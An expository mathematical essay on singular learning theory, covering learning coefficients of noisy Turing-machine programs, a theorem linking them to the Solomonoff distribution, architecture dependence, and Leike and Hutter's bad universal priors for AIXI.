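A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves a head along a tape of symbols and is always in one of finitely many states. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of the symbol under the head and the current state. Each row gives a symbol to write, the next state, and a move (left, right or none). The universal machine looks up these rows on a separate tape.

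Clift and colleagues make this process continuous in four steps.

1. They replace each entry of the table by a probability distribution. An entry that used to be "accept" may become "accept with probability 0.99, reject with probability 0.01".
2. Whenever the universal machine looks up an entry, it draws a fresh sample from that distribution.
3. The machine runs for a fixed number of steps. The probability of each final state is then a polynomial in the probabilities in the table.
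4. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct final state.

An ordinary program is a point where every entry is certain. If it gives the right answer on every input, its loss is zero, so the exact solutions are among the minima of the loss. With a uniform prior over the noisy tables, Watanabe's λ is defined for the problem of finding the program. The simulated machines all share one fixed set of symbols and states, so the number of parameters is finite.

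### A machine that looks for an A

One of their test problems, detectA, is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A and to reject it otherwise. The machine has three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, and starts in the state "reject" on the first symbol of the string. The program below solves the problem. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, later analysed it in detail.

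| Symbol read | State | Writes | Next state | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank | reject | none |
| blank | accept | blank | accept | none |
| A | reject | A | accept | none |
| A | accept | A | accept | none |
| B | reject | B | reject | right |
| B | accept | B | accept | none |

The machine moves right over the Bs until it finds an A or reaches the blank at the end. Each row has two free parameters for the written symbol, one for the next state and two for the move, so the six rows have 30 parameters. Many changes to them don't affect the result. For example, it doesn't matter what the machine writes once it has accepted. Clift and colleagues give a family of exact solutions with 14 free directions. Each of the other 16 directions adds at most ½ to λ, so λ ≤ 8, while a regular model with 30 parameters would have λ = 15.

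They also estimated λ by sampling noisy tables, using sets of 200 random strings. When the strings had 4 to 7 symbols, the estimates were 8.1 and 6.5 at two settings of the sampler. With strings of up to 10 symbols, they fell to 3.2 and 3.4. But the true λ can't fall when longer strings are added, because a table then has to be right on the new strings as well as the old ones.

The sampler's settings are a likely explanation. The formula behind the estimates implies that the sampled tables had an average excess loss of about 0.10 to 0.25 nats per string. Only 2 to 3 percent of the strings contained no A, so a table that ignores its input and accepts with a fixed probability of 97 or 98 percent has an excess loss of only about 0.09 to 0.13 nats. The sampler could therefore barely distinguish a machine that looks for an A from one that nearly always accepts. Clift and colleagues aimed only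 for rough estimates with little computation, and these are too rough to test the bound. In a harder problem with 240 parameters, where the machine checks whether a string has as many As as Bs, they obtained estimates of about 4, while half the parameter count is 120.

### Code length as an upper bound

Their Theorem 4.1 turns the counting of free directions into a general rule. Let N be the number of available symbols and M the number of available states. Each row of the table then has M + N free numbers. Suppose that some program solves the problem using only N′ of the symbols and M′ of the states. The machine never uses the other rows, so they can contain anything. The M′N′ rows in use fix M′N′(M + N) parameters, and each of these adds at most ½ to λ. If c is the smallest value of M′N′ for any program that solves the problem, then

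λ ≤ ½ (M + N) × c

For example, a machine with 10 symbols and 10 states has 100 rows and 2,000 parameters. If a program with three symbols and two states solves the problem, it uses six rows and fixes 120 parameters, which lowers the upper bound on λ from 1,000 to 60.

Clift and colleagues call c the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem, although c counts rows of a table and K counts bits. They state that the two agree up to a constant factor for the task of printing one fixed string, if the machine has enough time. c is a coarse count because it includes every combination of the symbols and states in use, even those that never occur. A machine for detectA needs both states and has to read the blank at the end of a string of Bs, so c = 6 and the bound is 15, which is no better than half the parameter count.

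The factor ½ also requires the loss to rise with the square of the distance from a solution, and these problems don't meet that condition. Clift and colleagues prove that when every input has one right answer, all solutions lie on the boundary of the parameter space. The loss near an exact program can then rise in proportion to the error rate. If the output depends on one symbol that the machine misreads with probability a, the loss is about a, so the volume with loss below ε is proportional to ε, and λ is 1 instead of ½. For such problems the argument still gives λ ≤ (M + N) × c, and the bound for detectA becomes 16 instead of 8.

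The bound is one-sided with or without the ½. It also concerns a single program, while the Solomonoff distribution in Troiani and Murfet's 2026 theorem sums over all programs.

### Programs that correct errors

Murfet told Bushnaq that error correction can lower the LLC, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose that the output depends on three symbols of the code, that the machine misreads them independently with probabilities a, b and c, and that the loss is proportional to the chance of a wrong output.

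If all three symbols must be right, the chance of failure is about a + b + c, the sum of their error rates. The error rates that keep this sum below ε fill a region of volume ε³/6, so the volume exponent is 3.

If the three symbols are copies of one another and the machine takes a majority vote, it fails only when it misreads at least two of them. The chance of failure is about ab + ac + bc, so error rates of around √ε are now small enough, and the volume of the good region is proportional to ε^(3/2). For ε = 0.0001, this region is about 12 million times as large as before, although both programs use three symbols.

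The table adds two programs that use only one symbol. The exponents in its last column are halved because the loss there is proportional to the square of the chance of failure.

| Program | Chance of failure | Exponent | Exponent with squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three symbols, all needed | a + b + c | 3 | 3/2 |
| Three copies, majority vote | ab + ac + bc | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| One symbol, read once | a | 1 | 1/2 |
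| One symbol, read three times, majority vote | 3a² | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Adding copies doesn't lower λ by itself. A single unprotected symbol has an exponent of 1, three copies with a vote have an exponent of 3/2, and the exponent rises towards 2 as the number of copies grows. With a vote, each copy adds less to the exponent, but the extra copies more than make up for this.

Reading the same symbol three times lowers the exponent from 1 to ½, because the machine draws a fresh sample each time. This protection requires more running time, which K does not measure, instead of extra copies. A real program would also need code to repeat the reading and count the votes, and errors in that code could undo the benefit. Murfet and Troiani therefore say that simple voting may help when the voting mechanism is protected, and that one has to check whether a given modification lowers λ under the chosen noise.

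They prove a general bound for programs of this kind. Choose d possible errors, each a particular wrong value for a particular entry, and keep the rest of the table exact. Suppose the program still gives the right output on every input whenever at most C of the chosen errors occur during a run. Then the LLC of this restricted model is at most

d / (2(C + 1))

With d = 3, the bound is 3/2 for C = 0 and 3/4 for C = 1, as in the last column of the table.

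The theorem has to restrict the errors because no program can correct all of them. If the machine misreads the next state in its last step, it ends in the wrong state and has no steps left to correct the mistake.

### How a program's structure shapes the loss

Murfet and Troiani use a slightly different model from the 2021 one. They mix a little uniform noise into both the true answers and the predictions, so no answer has probability zero. Near a correct program, the excess loss is then within constant factors of a polynomial H, which is the squared probability of a wrong output, averaged over inputs. Errors therefore count as in the squared column, which justifies the factor ½ in the earlier theorem.

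Their main result expresses every coefficient in the power series of H around a program through counts of harmful errors. For an error i and an input x, let Aᵢ(x) be the number of lookups at which this error, occurring alone, would make the output wrong. If wᵢ is the probability of error i, the second derivatives of H at the program are

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 × the average over x of Aᵢ(x) × Aⱼ(x)

The higher coefficients contain similar counts for several errors at once. To second order, H is therefore flat along the directions of errors that never matter alone, and along directions that arise when the effects of some errors are combinations of the effects of others.

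They calculated all these counts for the detectA program above, running it for two steps on each of the six strings of one or two symbols. Of the 30 possible single errors, 24 never change the output. The counts for the other six are as follows.

| Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a blank in "reject", accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On A in "reject", fails to accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
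| On A in "accept", goes back to "reject" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On B in "reject", accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| On B in "reject", doesn't move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| On B in "reject", moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Failing to accept on an A does no harm if the string begins with A, because the machine stays on the A and can accept in the second step. On the string BA, the machine reaches the A only in the last step, so it cannot try again. The two wrong moves on a B also matter only for BA, so these three errors together account for one curved direction. H curves in only four of the 30 directions.

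Some of the flatness comes from unused code. Ten of the 24 harmless errors are in the rows for a blank or a B in the state "accept", which the machine never reaches on these inputs. Such errors can still cause wrong answers in combination. For example, if the machine overwrites the A with a B and then misreads the row for B in "accept", it can reject the string A.

Since the program corrects any one of the 24 errors, the general bound with C = 1 shows that the LLC is at most 6 for a model that allows only those errors. Murfet and Troiani make no claim about the full model, but the bound is easy to extend. The remaining six errors raise the chance of failure at most in proportion to their rates, so with a squared loss each adds at most ½ to the LLC. The LLC of the full program is therefore at most 9, compared with the upper bound of 15 given by half the parameter count.

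Other features of a program also affect H. Suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two classes and then handles each class with its own rows. An error in the rows for one class never affects how the program handles the other, so the product Aᵢ(x) × Aⱼ(x) is zero whenever i and j belong to different classes. The matrix of second derivatives then has blocks of zeros between the two parts of the program.

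These differences matter to a Bayesian learner because two correct programs make identical predictions, so if we again leave out the smaller terms, only the ln n term separates them. The posterior odds between their neighbourhoods then grow like n raised to the difference in their LLCs. With a difference of 0.75 and a million examples, the odds are about 30,000 to 1 for the program with the lower LLC. Structural Bayesianism is Murfet and Troiani's name for the view that the posterior can favour one algorithm over another that computes the same function.

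The examples don't include a pair of correct programs whose full LLCs are known to differ. They compare the detectA program with a second machine that solves the same problem, but only for one possible error, and both have a coefficient of ½ in that case.

### The choice of inputs and noise

The program for detectA has the same length whatever strings it receives, but its LLC depends on them. If the only inputs are A, AB and AA, five of the six errors in the table of counts become harmless, leaving only the error of going back to "reject". H then curves in one direction instead of four. For a finite set of inputs, λ depends on which inputs occur and not on how often, because making a string rarer changes the loss by at most a constant factor. Removing a string altogether can allow part of the code to vary without changing the loss.

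The kind of noise matters just as much. Reading one symbol three times helps only because the machine draws a new sample at each reading. If it drew the symbol once and kept that value for the whole run, an error would affect all three readings. The chance of failure would again be a, and the exponent would return from ½ to 1, even though the program's text, length and output would be unchanged.

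Samples in Murfet and Troiani's model are more independent than they would be in most physical machines. Whenever the universal machine uses an intermediate result that depends on uncertain code, it recomputes the result from new samples. It can therefore read the current state as "reject" in one comparison and "accept" in the next, and follow two rows of the table or none. The LLC also depends on the number of steps and on the choice of universal machine.

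Murfet and Troiani chose this noise because it gives an exact relation between the loss and how the program works. They expect many other ways of making code continuous to preserve a link between λ and program length, since unused code can usually still vary freely, but they expect no general link to a program's inner structure. In a neural network, the architecture determines how small changes to the weights disturb the computation. Murfet and Troiani hypothesize that a network's loss also reflects the structure of its algorithm, but their theorems cover only Turing machines.

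## The 2026 theorem linking the learning coefficient to the Solomonoff distribution

In September 2026, Troiani and Murfet linked λ to the Solomonoff distribution M, which adds up the contributions of all programs. Their argument differs from the one that gives the bound for a single program. Some of the programs in the sum are samplers, which read their code from the first part of the input and use all the later bits as coin tosses. Troiani and Murfet build a sampler that imitates Bayesian learning in a given parametrized model. They prove that its probability of producing any given data is within a constant factor of the model's evidence Zₙ. Watanabe's formula then relates the evidence to λ.

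### What the model must satisfy

The data are n observations, each a string of b bits, so an observation has 2^b possible values. The model has d parameters and must meet four conditions.

- The parameters lie in a closed and bounded region.
- The probabilities vary smoothly enough that moving the parameters a given distance changes each probability by at most a known multiple of that distance.
- Every possible observation has at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the parameters are.
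- An algorithm can compute the model's probabilities and the prior probability of each cell in a grid over the parameters.

The second and third conditions together limit how fast the logarithm of a probability can change with the parameters, and the sampler depends on that limit. The third condition excludes models that can give an answer a probability of one, such as the 2021 model of Turing machines with errors, where an exact program gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. The later version avoids this problem by adding a little noise.

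Under these four conditions, the comparison between M and the evidence holds for every string of data. The formula with λ also requires Watanabe's conditions, such as independent observations and an analytic loss. The loss of a ReLU network has kinks, so it isn't analytic, and only the comparison with the evidence applies to such a network, even if it meets the four conditions.

### How the sampler works

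Troiani and Murfet first rescale the parameters to fit in a cube with sides of length 1. The sampler then works as follows.

1. It starts with the whole cube as its current cell.
2. Before writing observation number t, it checks whether the current cell is small enough. If not, it cuts the cell in half along every axis, which gives 2^d smaller cells, and picks one at random in proportion to its prior probability. It repeats this until the cell is small enough.
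3. It draws observation t from the model's distribution at the centre of the current cell.
4. It keeps the cell and moves on to observation t + 1.

A cell is small enough if moving from its centre to any other parameter in the cell changes the log probability of each possible observation by at most 1/t². The errors then add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645 nats, even if the sampler runs forever.

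The cells shrink towards a single parameter, which is distributed according to the prior. The sampler is therefore almost equivalent to drawing one parameter from the prior and then drawing all the data from the model at that parameter. That simpler procedure would produce the data with probability exactly Zₙ. The sampler produces the data with a probability within a factor of e^1.645, or about 5.2, of Zₙ.

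Troiani and Murfet need one fixed machine that works for every number of observations n. Their sampler receives neither the data nor n, and it refines its cell as it goes. Choosing a fine grid for a known n would be simpler, but the program would then have to contain n. For most n this takes about log₂ n bits, or ln n nats, which would increase a term of ½ ln n to 1½ ln n. Storing only the fineness of the grid would take roughly ln ln n nats, which is still as large as the multiplicity term in Watanabe's formula. They took the core idea of their construction from a two-part code in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), by Einar Urdshals and colleagues.

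Let ℓ be the length in bits of the sampler's program, including the description of the model. A random input begins with this program with probability 2^(−ℓ), so by dominance

M(data) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) × e^(−π²/6) × Zₙ

Taking logarithms and inserting Watanabe's formula gives the theorem:

−ln M(data) ≤ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

The bounded term can be large because it includes 0.693 × ℓ + 1.645 nats, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. The length of a 10,000-bit program contributes 6,931 nats, while λ ln n is only 691 nats for λ = 50 and a million observations.

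Hutter had already related M to the evidence in 2007, when he argued that M is at least 2^(−K(ξ)) times any computable mixture ξ, including mixtures over continuous parameters. He concluded that every error bound for such a mixture also holds for M, up to a constant, even when the true distribution is not computable. He used the classical (d/2) ln n for the term that grows with n. Troiani and Murfet construct the machine under explicit conditions and extend the result to singular models, where λ replaces d/2.

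### A coin with two parameters

Troiani and Murfet illustrate the sampler with a model of a biased coin. It has two parameters between 0 and 1, a uniform prior, and

p(1|w) = (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16

The probability of a 1 therefore lies between 1/4 and 3/8. For the first toss the sampler uses the centre of the square, where the probability is 5/16. It then cuts the square into quarters, picks one, and uses the centre of that quarter for the second toss. The table shows how the cells shrink if the run continues.

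| Toss | Halvings so far | Number of possible cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 million | 39 | 3 × 10²³ |

The predictions depend only on the sum w₁ + w₂. If the true probability is 5/16, every point on the diagonal w₁ + w₂ = 1 is optimal, and the excess loss near the diagonal is about (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²/110. The parameters with excess loss below ε form a strip with width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ and m = 1. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, λ is below d/2 whenever the set of optimal parameters has positive dimension, as it does here.

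The same calculation works for any true probability strictly between 1/4 and 3/8. At 1/4, only the corner where both parameters are zero is optimal. The good region is then a triangle whose area is proportional to ε, and λ = 1.

By the millionth toss the sampler has used 78 random bits to choose its cell. Many cells predict the data about equally well, so the choice counts for fewer bits in the theorem. If the truth is 5/16, about one cell in 48 has an excess loss below one millionth, so the number is only about log₂ 48, or 5.6. With a hundred times as much data, the strip has to be ten times narrower, which adds ½ ln 100, or about 2.3 nats.

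In a March 2026 preprint, *Learning coefficients, fractals, and trees in parameter space*, Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago prove that λ is also the exponent with which a similar tree of cells shrinks. They choose a threshold t and remove every cell that contains no parameter with excess loss below t. The prior probability of the remaining branches shrinks like t^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. In the coin example, 2.1 percent of the prior remains at a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 0.21 percent at 10⁻⁸. Reducing the threshold by a factor of 100 reduces the remaining share by a factor of 10, so the exponent is again ½. Troiani and Murfet compare this construction with their own. Removing cells requires knowing the truth, while their sampler keeps all the cells and the data determine which ones matter. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) similarly treats the LLC as a kind of fractal dimension, which describes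 how the volume of water in a basin falls as its level drops.

### When the truth is a computable number

The number 5/16 is computable, and a short program can use random input bits to simulate μ, the coin with that probability. We can apply dominance to this program directly, without the two-parameter model. Define the excess loss under M as −ln M(data) minus the total loss of the best parameter. Its average is at most 0.693 × K(μ) nats, which doesn't grow with n.

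Hutter had already contrasted this fixed limit with the excess log loss of a Bayesian mixture over parameters, which nearly always grows like (d/2) ln n even when the truth is computable. Troiani and Murfet's inequality is therefore correct for 5/16, but the gap between its two sides grows without bound because the model's free energy has a ½ ln n term that −ln M lacks.

Suppose the program for the coin is k bits longer than the program for the sampler. If we ignore the smaller constants, the fixed limit is better once n exceeds 4^k, which is about a million for k = 10 and a trillion for k = 20. But the program for the coin doesn't have to keep track of any cells, so it could be the shorter one, and then the fixed limit is better almost from the start.

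For a complicated truth, the logarithmic bound can remain better for much longer. Suppose the truth has d independent parameters, each stored as k unpredictable bits. A program that contains them all needs about d × k bits, while the logarithmic bound for a regular model is (d/2) log₂ n bits after n observations. The two are equal at n = 4^k, whatever d is. With 16 bits per parameter this is about 4.3 billion observations, and with 32 bits it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

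### When a logarithmic cost is unavoidable

Dominance gives only upper bounds on the excess code length, so a lower bound needs another argument. For regular models with k parameters, Barron and Hengartner (1998), in *Information theory and superefficiency*, rely on a theorem of Jorma Rissanen. He proved that the excess length of any code is asymptotically at least (k/2) log n, except when the true parameter belongs to a set of volume zero. The set of all computable parameters has volume zero, because there are only countably many programs.

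Dębowski (2009), in *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution*, obtained a related result for any computable Bayesian mixture. For all parameters outside a set of prior probability zero, the code based on the mixture eventually comes within slightly more than log₂ n bits of the length of the shortest program for the data. This margin is too wide to determine whether a coefficient is ½ or zero.

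A sharper result for M follows by adapting a step in Dębowski's proof, although neither he nor Troiani and Murfet state it.

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and then draw data from the model at that parameter. The probability of getting the data x is Zₙ(x).
2. The average of M(x)/Zₙ(x) over such data is the sum of M(x) over all possible x, which is at most 1.
3. A positive quantity whose average is at most 1 exceeds 1,000 with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. With a probability of at least 99.9 percent, −ln M is therefore at most 6.9 nats below −ln Zₙ.

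The ratio cannot rise on average as more observations arrive, so a standard inequality for such quantities extends the third step to all n at once. Together with the theorem, this shows that the excess loss under M is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n, up to a term that doesn't grow with n, for all true parameters outside a set of prior probability zero. If someone draws the coin's parameters from the prior, the excess loss of ½ ln n is unavoidable with probability 1. Every computable value, including 5/16, is an exception.

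Non-computable numbers can be exceptions too. Suppose fair coin tosses determine every odd-numbered binary digit of a coin's bias, and every even-numbered digit is 0. The first n observations determine about ½ log₂ n digits of the bias, but half of those digits are known in advance. The same argument with a prior over only such numbers gives an excess loss of ¼ ln n under M. For a learner with a uniform prior over all biases, λ is still ½.

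These exceptions matter for singular models. Consider a network that predicts a binary label from inputs x of several sizes, with log odds w₁ × tanh(w₂x), where tanh is an S-shaped function. If both true weights are nonzero, the data determine them up to a shared change of sign, and λ = 1. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the network gives the correct probabilities whenever either weight is zero, and λ = ½. But a fair coin has a very short program, so if the inputs also come from a source with a short program, the excess code length under M is a small constant, and its coefficient of ln n is zero.

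In a model with analytic probabilities, the predictions can change in the same number of independent directions at almost every parameter, so λ has the same value for all truths outside a set of prior probability zero. The truths with unusually low λ, which make λ interesting as a measure of simplicity, therefore all lie in the set where the lower limit may fail.

If such a truth is not computable, M can still have a lower log loss than the model being used, because the theorem holds for every computable model separately. Suppose each observation is a pair of bits with the same randomly chosen bias. A model with a separate parameter for each bit has λ = 1, while a model with one shared parameter has λ = ½. After a million observations, the λ ln n terms are 13.8 and 6.9 nats. The smaller term limits the growth of −ln M, while a learner that uses only the first model still has the larger one.

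### Many programs and one short program

In the coin example, the sampler's large contribution to M comes from a huge number of long inputs, none of which is likely on its own. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, a 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argues that this kind of multiplicity should count as simplicity in general. Soares defines the alt-complexity of a function as

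−log₂ of the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that compute it

Two 17-bit programs then count as much as one 16-bit program. Soares also gives a case in which the shortest program makes the less likely prediction. If one 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1, the total weight is 2/32 for a 0 and 3/32 for a 1, so the probability of a 1 is 60 percent.

His motivation was that some programs contain arbitrary choices. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, but if every position works equally well, the choice shouldn't make the scene count as more complex. The sampler's choice among good cells is similar. Naming a cell after a million tosses takes 78 bits, but the choice adds only 5.6 bits of complexity because so many other cells would have worked.

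Unused code is another source of multiplicity. In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Bushnaq asked whether Solomonoff's theory favours short programs twice, once through their weight and again because they leave more room for code that never runs. One person replied with a calculation showing why the second effect is small. A 1,000-bit program has 2^1,000 versions with 1,000 bits of unused code, but each version is 1,000 bits longer and so has at most 1/2^1,000 of the original's weight. Marking where the unused code ends takes a few more bits. If it takes ten, these versions together add less than 0.1 percent to the weight of the original program. Bushnaq was more interested in the converse, that equal weights already favour short programs, which is the idea behind the second claim of his proof sketch.

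Alt-complexity counts every program that prints a string, but for a finite string it differs from K by at most a constant that depends on the programming language. Readers of Soares's post pointed this out, and he added it to the post. The bound holds because an algorithm can search for programs that print the string and keep a running total of their weights, and these totals can be used to construct a short program for the string. Soares replied that the two measures could still differ meaningfully within that bound. If the constant is 10 bits, a single short program might account for only about a thousandth of the total weight.

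The difference between M and K matters for a term as small as λ ln n. For M, a program's output only has to begin with the data, but K(data) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops, so that program also has to determine n. Dębowski's upper bound on K(data) is therefore −log₂ Zₙ plus K(n) and a constant, while the bound on M has no K(n) term. For most n, K(n) is at least about log₂ n bits, twice the ½ log₂ n term in the coin example.

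For hypotheses about endless sequences, even the constant limit probably fails. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang explains that no algorithm can check in general whether two programs compute the same function, since they might differ on an untried input. The running total therefore can't be computed, and Lang knows of no other way to turn many long programs into a short one.

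Lang also gives an example, in reply to a reader, showing that M doesn't determine the weights of individual hypotheses. Suppose there are three hypotheses, and the third is an equal mixture of the first two. Giving all three a weight of 1/3 leads to the same predictions as giving the first two a weight of 1/2 each and the third none. The same ambiguity affects the link between M and λ. The total probability of the data is the same whether one treats the whole Bayesian mixture as a single hypothesis with a short program or divides its weight among smaller regions of parameter space. The learning coefficient in the theorem describes how much of that mixture predicts the data well, not the weight that the universal prior gives to the true hypothesis. That weight is 2^(−K(μ)) if the truth is computable and zero if no program can even approximate its probabilities from below.

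## How far each measure depends on the chosen machine or architecture

A function's learning coefficient depends on the model used to represent it. Lau and colleagues show this with a small model in which a random lookup table has a lower λ than the identity function, which returns its input. K also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, but switching from one machine to another changes K by at most a fixed amount.

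### A lookup table with a lower λ than the identity

The model has one parameter w between 0 and 1, and its prediction for an input x is

f(x, w) = w⁸ × identity(x) + (1 − w⁸) × table(x)

plus random noise. At w = 1 it computes the identity, and at w = 0 it computes the table. The identity has a very short program, while a program for the table has to contain all of its entries.

With Gaussian noise, the excess loss is proportional to the average squared difference between the model's function and the true one. We can choose units that make the constant 1.

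- If the table is the truth, the model's error is proportional to w⁸ and the excess loss is w¹⁶. This is below ε when w is below ε^(1/16), so λ = 1/16.
- If the identity is the truth, the error is proportional to 1 − w⁸, which is about 8(1 − w) near w = 1. The excess loss is about 64(1 − w)², so λ = 1/2.

When ε is one millionth, the good region is 42 percent of the interval for the table and about 0.0125 percent for the identity. After a million observations, the λ ln n term is 0.9 nats for the table and 6.9 nats for the identity.

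The difference comes entirely from the eighth power. If we replace w⁸ with 1 − (1 − w)⁸, the model can still represent the same functions, but the identity has λ = 1/16 and the table has λ = 1/2.

Lau and colleagues use the example to separate model complexity, which is how hard a function is for one particular model to represent, from model-independent complexity, such as K, which describes the task itself. They class the LLC as model complexity. A preference for low λ therefore can't by itself explain why neural networks favour simple functions, because "simple" would then just mean whatever the network favours.

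They also call their example contrived, because its parameter only blends two functions chosen in advance, whereas the weights of a real network determine the algorithm it runs, more like source code than tuning constants. They hope that neural networks belong to some broader class of models in which the LLC is largely independent of the model, but leave this to future work.

### Changes of coordinates and changes of architecture

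A change of coordinates that is smooth in both directions does not affect the exponent λ. Near a given point, it scales volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so the volume V(ε) changes by at most a constant factor, which leaves the exponent the same. The volume at a fixed ε can still change.

The substitution v = w⁸ in the constructed model doesn't meet this condition. It is smooth, but its inverse, w = v^(1/8), is infinitely steep at zero. In terms of v, the model is a plain blend of the two functions, and with a uniform prior over v both have λ = 1/2. If we convert the old prior to v as well, it concentrates near v = 0 and the table's λ stays at 1/16. A learner's λ therefore changes when someone chooses new coordinates and puts a new uniform prior on them.

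A change of architecture can add parameters and new kinds of degeneracy, so it usually isn't a change of coordinates. Exact learning coefficients are known for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reproduces Miki Aoyagi's formula for them. The table applies this formula to networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and ten units in each hidden layer. These networks can all represent exactly the same functions.

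| Matrices | Parameters | λ if the true output is always zero | λ if the true map is invertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 500 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 50 |

A linear network with one matrix is a regular model, so every function has the same λ. Adding matrices lowers λ for the zero map but not for an invertible map, so depth creates a preference for the zero map over invertible ones. Furman and Lau also applied the formula to random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers, and λ fell with depth even though the number of parameters rose.

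The architecture's effect on the free energy grows with the number of observations n. For the zero map, the free energies with one matrix and with ten differ by 22.5 ln n, which is 311 nats after a million observations and 466 after a billion.

### The invariance theorem for K

K has a guarantee that λ lacks. For any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

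K on U′ ≤ K on U + c

Here c is the length of a program that simulates U on U′, and this simulator can be put in front of any program for U. The same argument works in the other direction, usually with a different constant. If one object is more complex than another on one machine by more than the sum of the two constants, it is also more complex on the other machine.

But the constant can be large enough to reverse any particular comparison. Suppose the lookup table takes 10,000 bits on U and the identity takes 50. We can build a machine that prints the table if the first bit of its input is 1, and otherwise runs the remaining bits on U. On this machine the table takes 1 bit and the identity takes 51. The theorem still holds, because a simulator of the new machine on U has to contain the table and so takes about 10,000 bits.

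This constant is also large compared with the effect of architecture in the example above. A difference of 22.5 ln n reaches 10,000 bits, or 6,931 nats, only after about 10¹³⁴ observations. The effect of the difference in λ grows without limit as n increases, but at any realistic sample size a badly chosen universal machine can do more harm.

If a short program on the new machine can simulate the original, changing machines does limited damage to a predictor, but there is no such limit for an agent that chooses actions. In the example, that program is 1 bit long, so the change adds at most about 1 bit to the bound on the predictor's total error.

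### How a bad machine can control AIXI

AIXI interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Its mixture ξ averages over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the value of taking action a after a history h is

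value(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) r + γ × (value of the best next action)]

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI's behaviour. For any computable policy π (a rule that picks an action after each history), they construct a universal prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow π. The construction uses a small number δ and has four steps.

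1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Form a new mixture with weight 1/2 on this environment and weight δ/2 on ξ. Since ξ includes every computable environment, the new mixture does too, and it corresponds to some universal machine.
3. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The data can't favour either one, so their shares of the posterior stay at 1/(1 + δ) and δ/(1 + δ).
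4. Departing from π earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most δ/(1 + δ). AIXI therefore follows π as long as ξ gives that policy a value above δ.

With δ = 0.01, AIXI is 99 percent sure that any departure from the given policy leads to permanent punishment. Departing is worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI will keep following the policy even if it earns only 2 percent of the maximum reward.

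The same change would have little effect on a learner that only predicts. The new mixture gives every sequence at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is at most 7.6 bits higher, however long the sequence. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it never takes the actions that it wrongly expects to turn out badly, so its initial bias lasts.

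Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets only every third bit right, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI do the same, and random guessing does better. The dogmatic prior doesn't force this behavior if AIXI maximizes only its next reward, because later punishment then doesn't affect its choice.

They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions, so every action looks equally good. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a Gödel prior, under which a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time takes no actions.

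Requiring short simulators in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine does not always exclude such machines as unnatural. For the dogmatic prior, simulating the reference machine on the chosen machine takes only about −log₂ δ bits. Simulating the chosen machine on the reference machine takes at most K(π) bits plus a few terms that don't depend on the policy, so a machine built around a policy as simple as "do nothing" can pass a fairly strict test. Leike and Hutter add that the test only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

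Tor Lattimore designed an agent that sometimes explores even when its prior implies that exploring is a bad choice. Its average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal machine defines the prior, but it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

Replacing K by λ would not remove the problem, because the argument applies to any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions, if one can choose the prior weights freely.

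### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, published by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse in November 2023, began a dispute centred on the choice of neural network architecture. Skalse asked why a network with 500,000 parameters generalizes well after training on 50,000 images of digits, when it could also fit those images with functions that fail on new ones. The reason must be the network's inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit the data equally well. For a Bayesian learner, this bias depends on the prior over parameters and on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Because Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, Skalse concluded that they can't explain why neural networks generalize better than other models the theorems cover.

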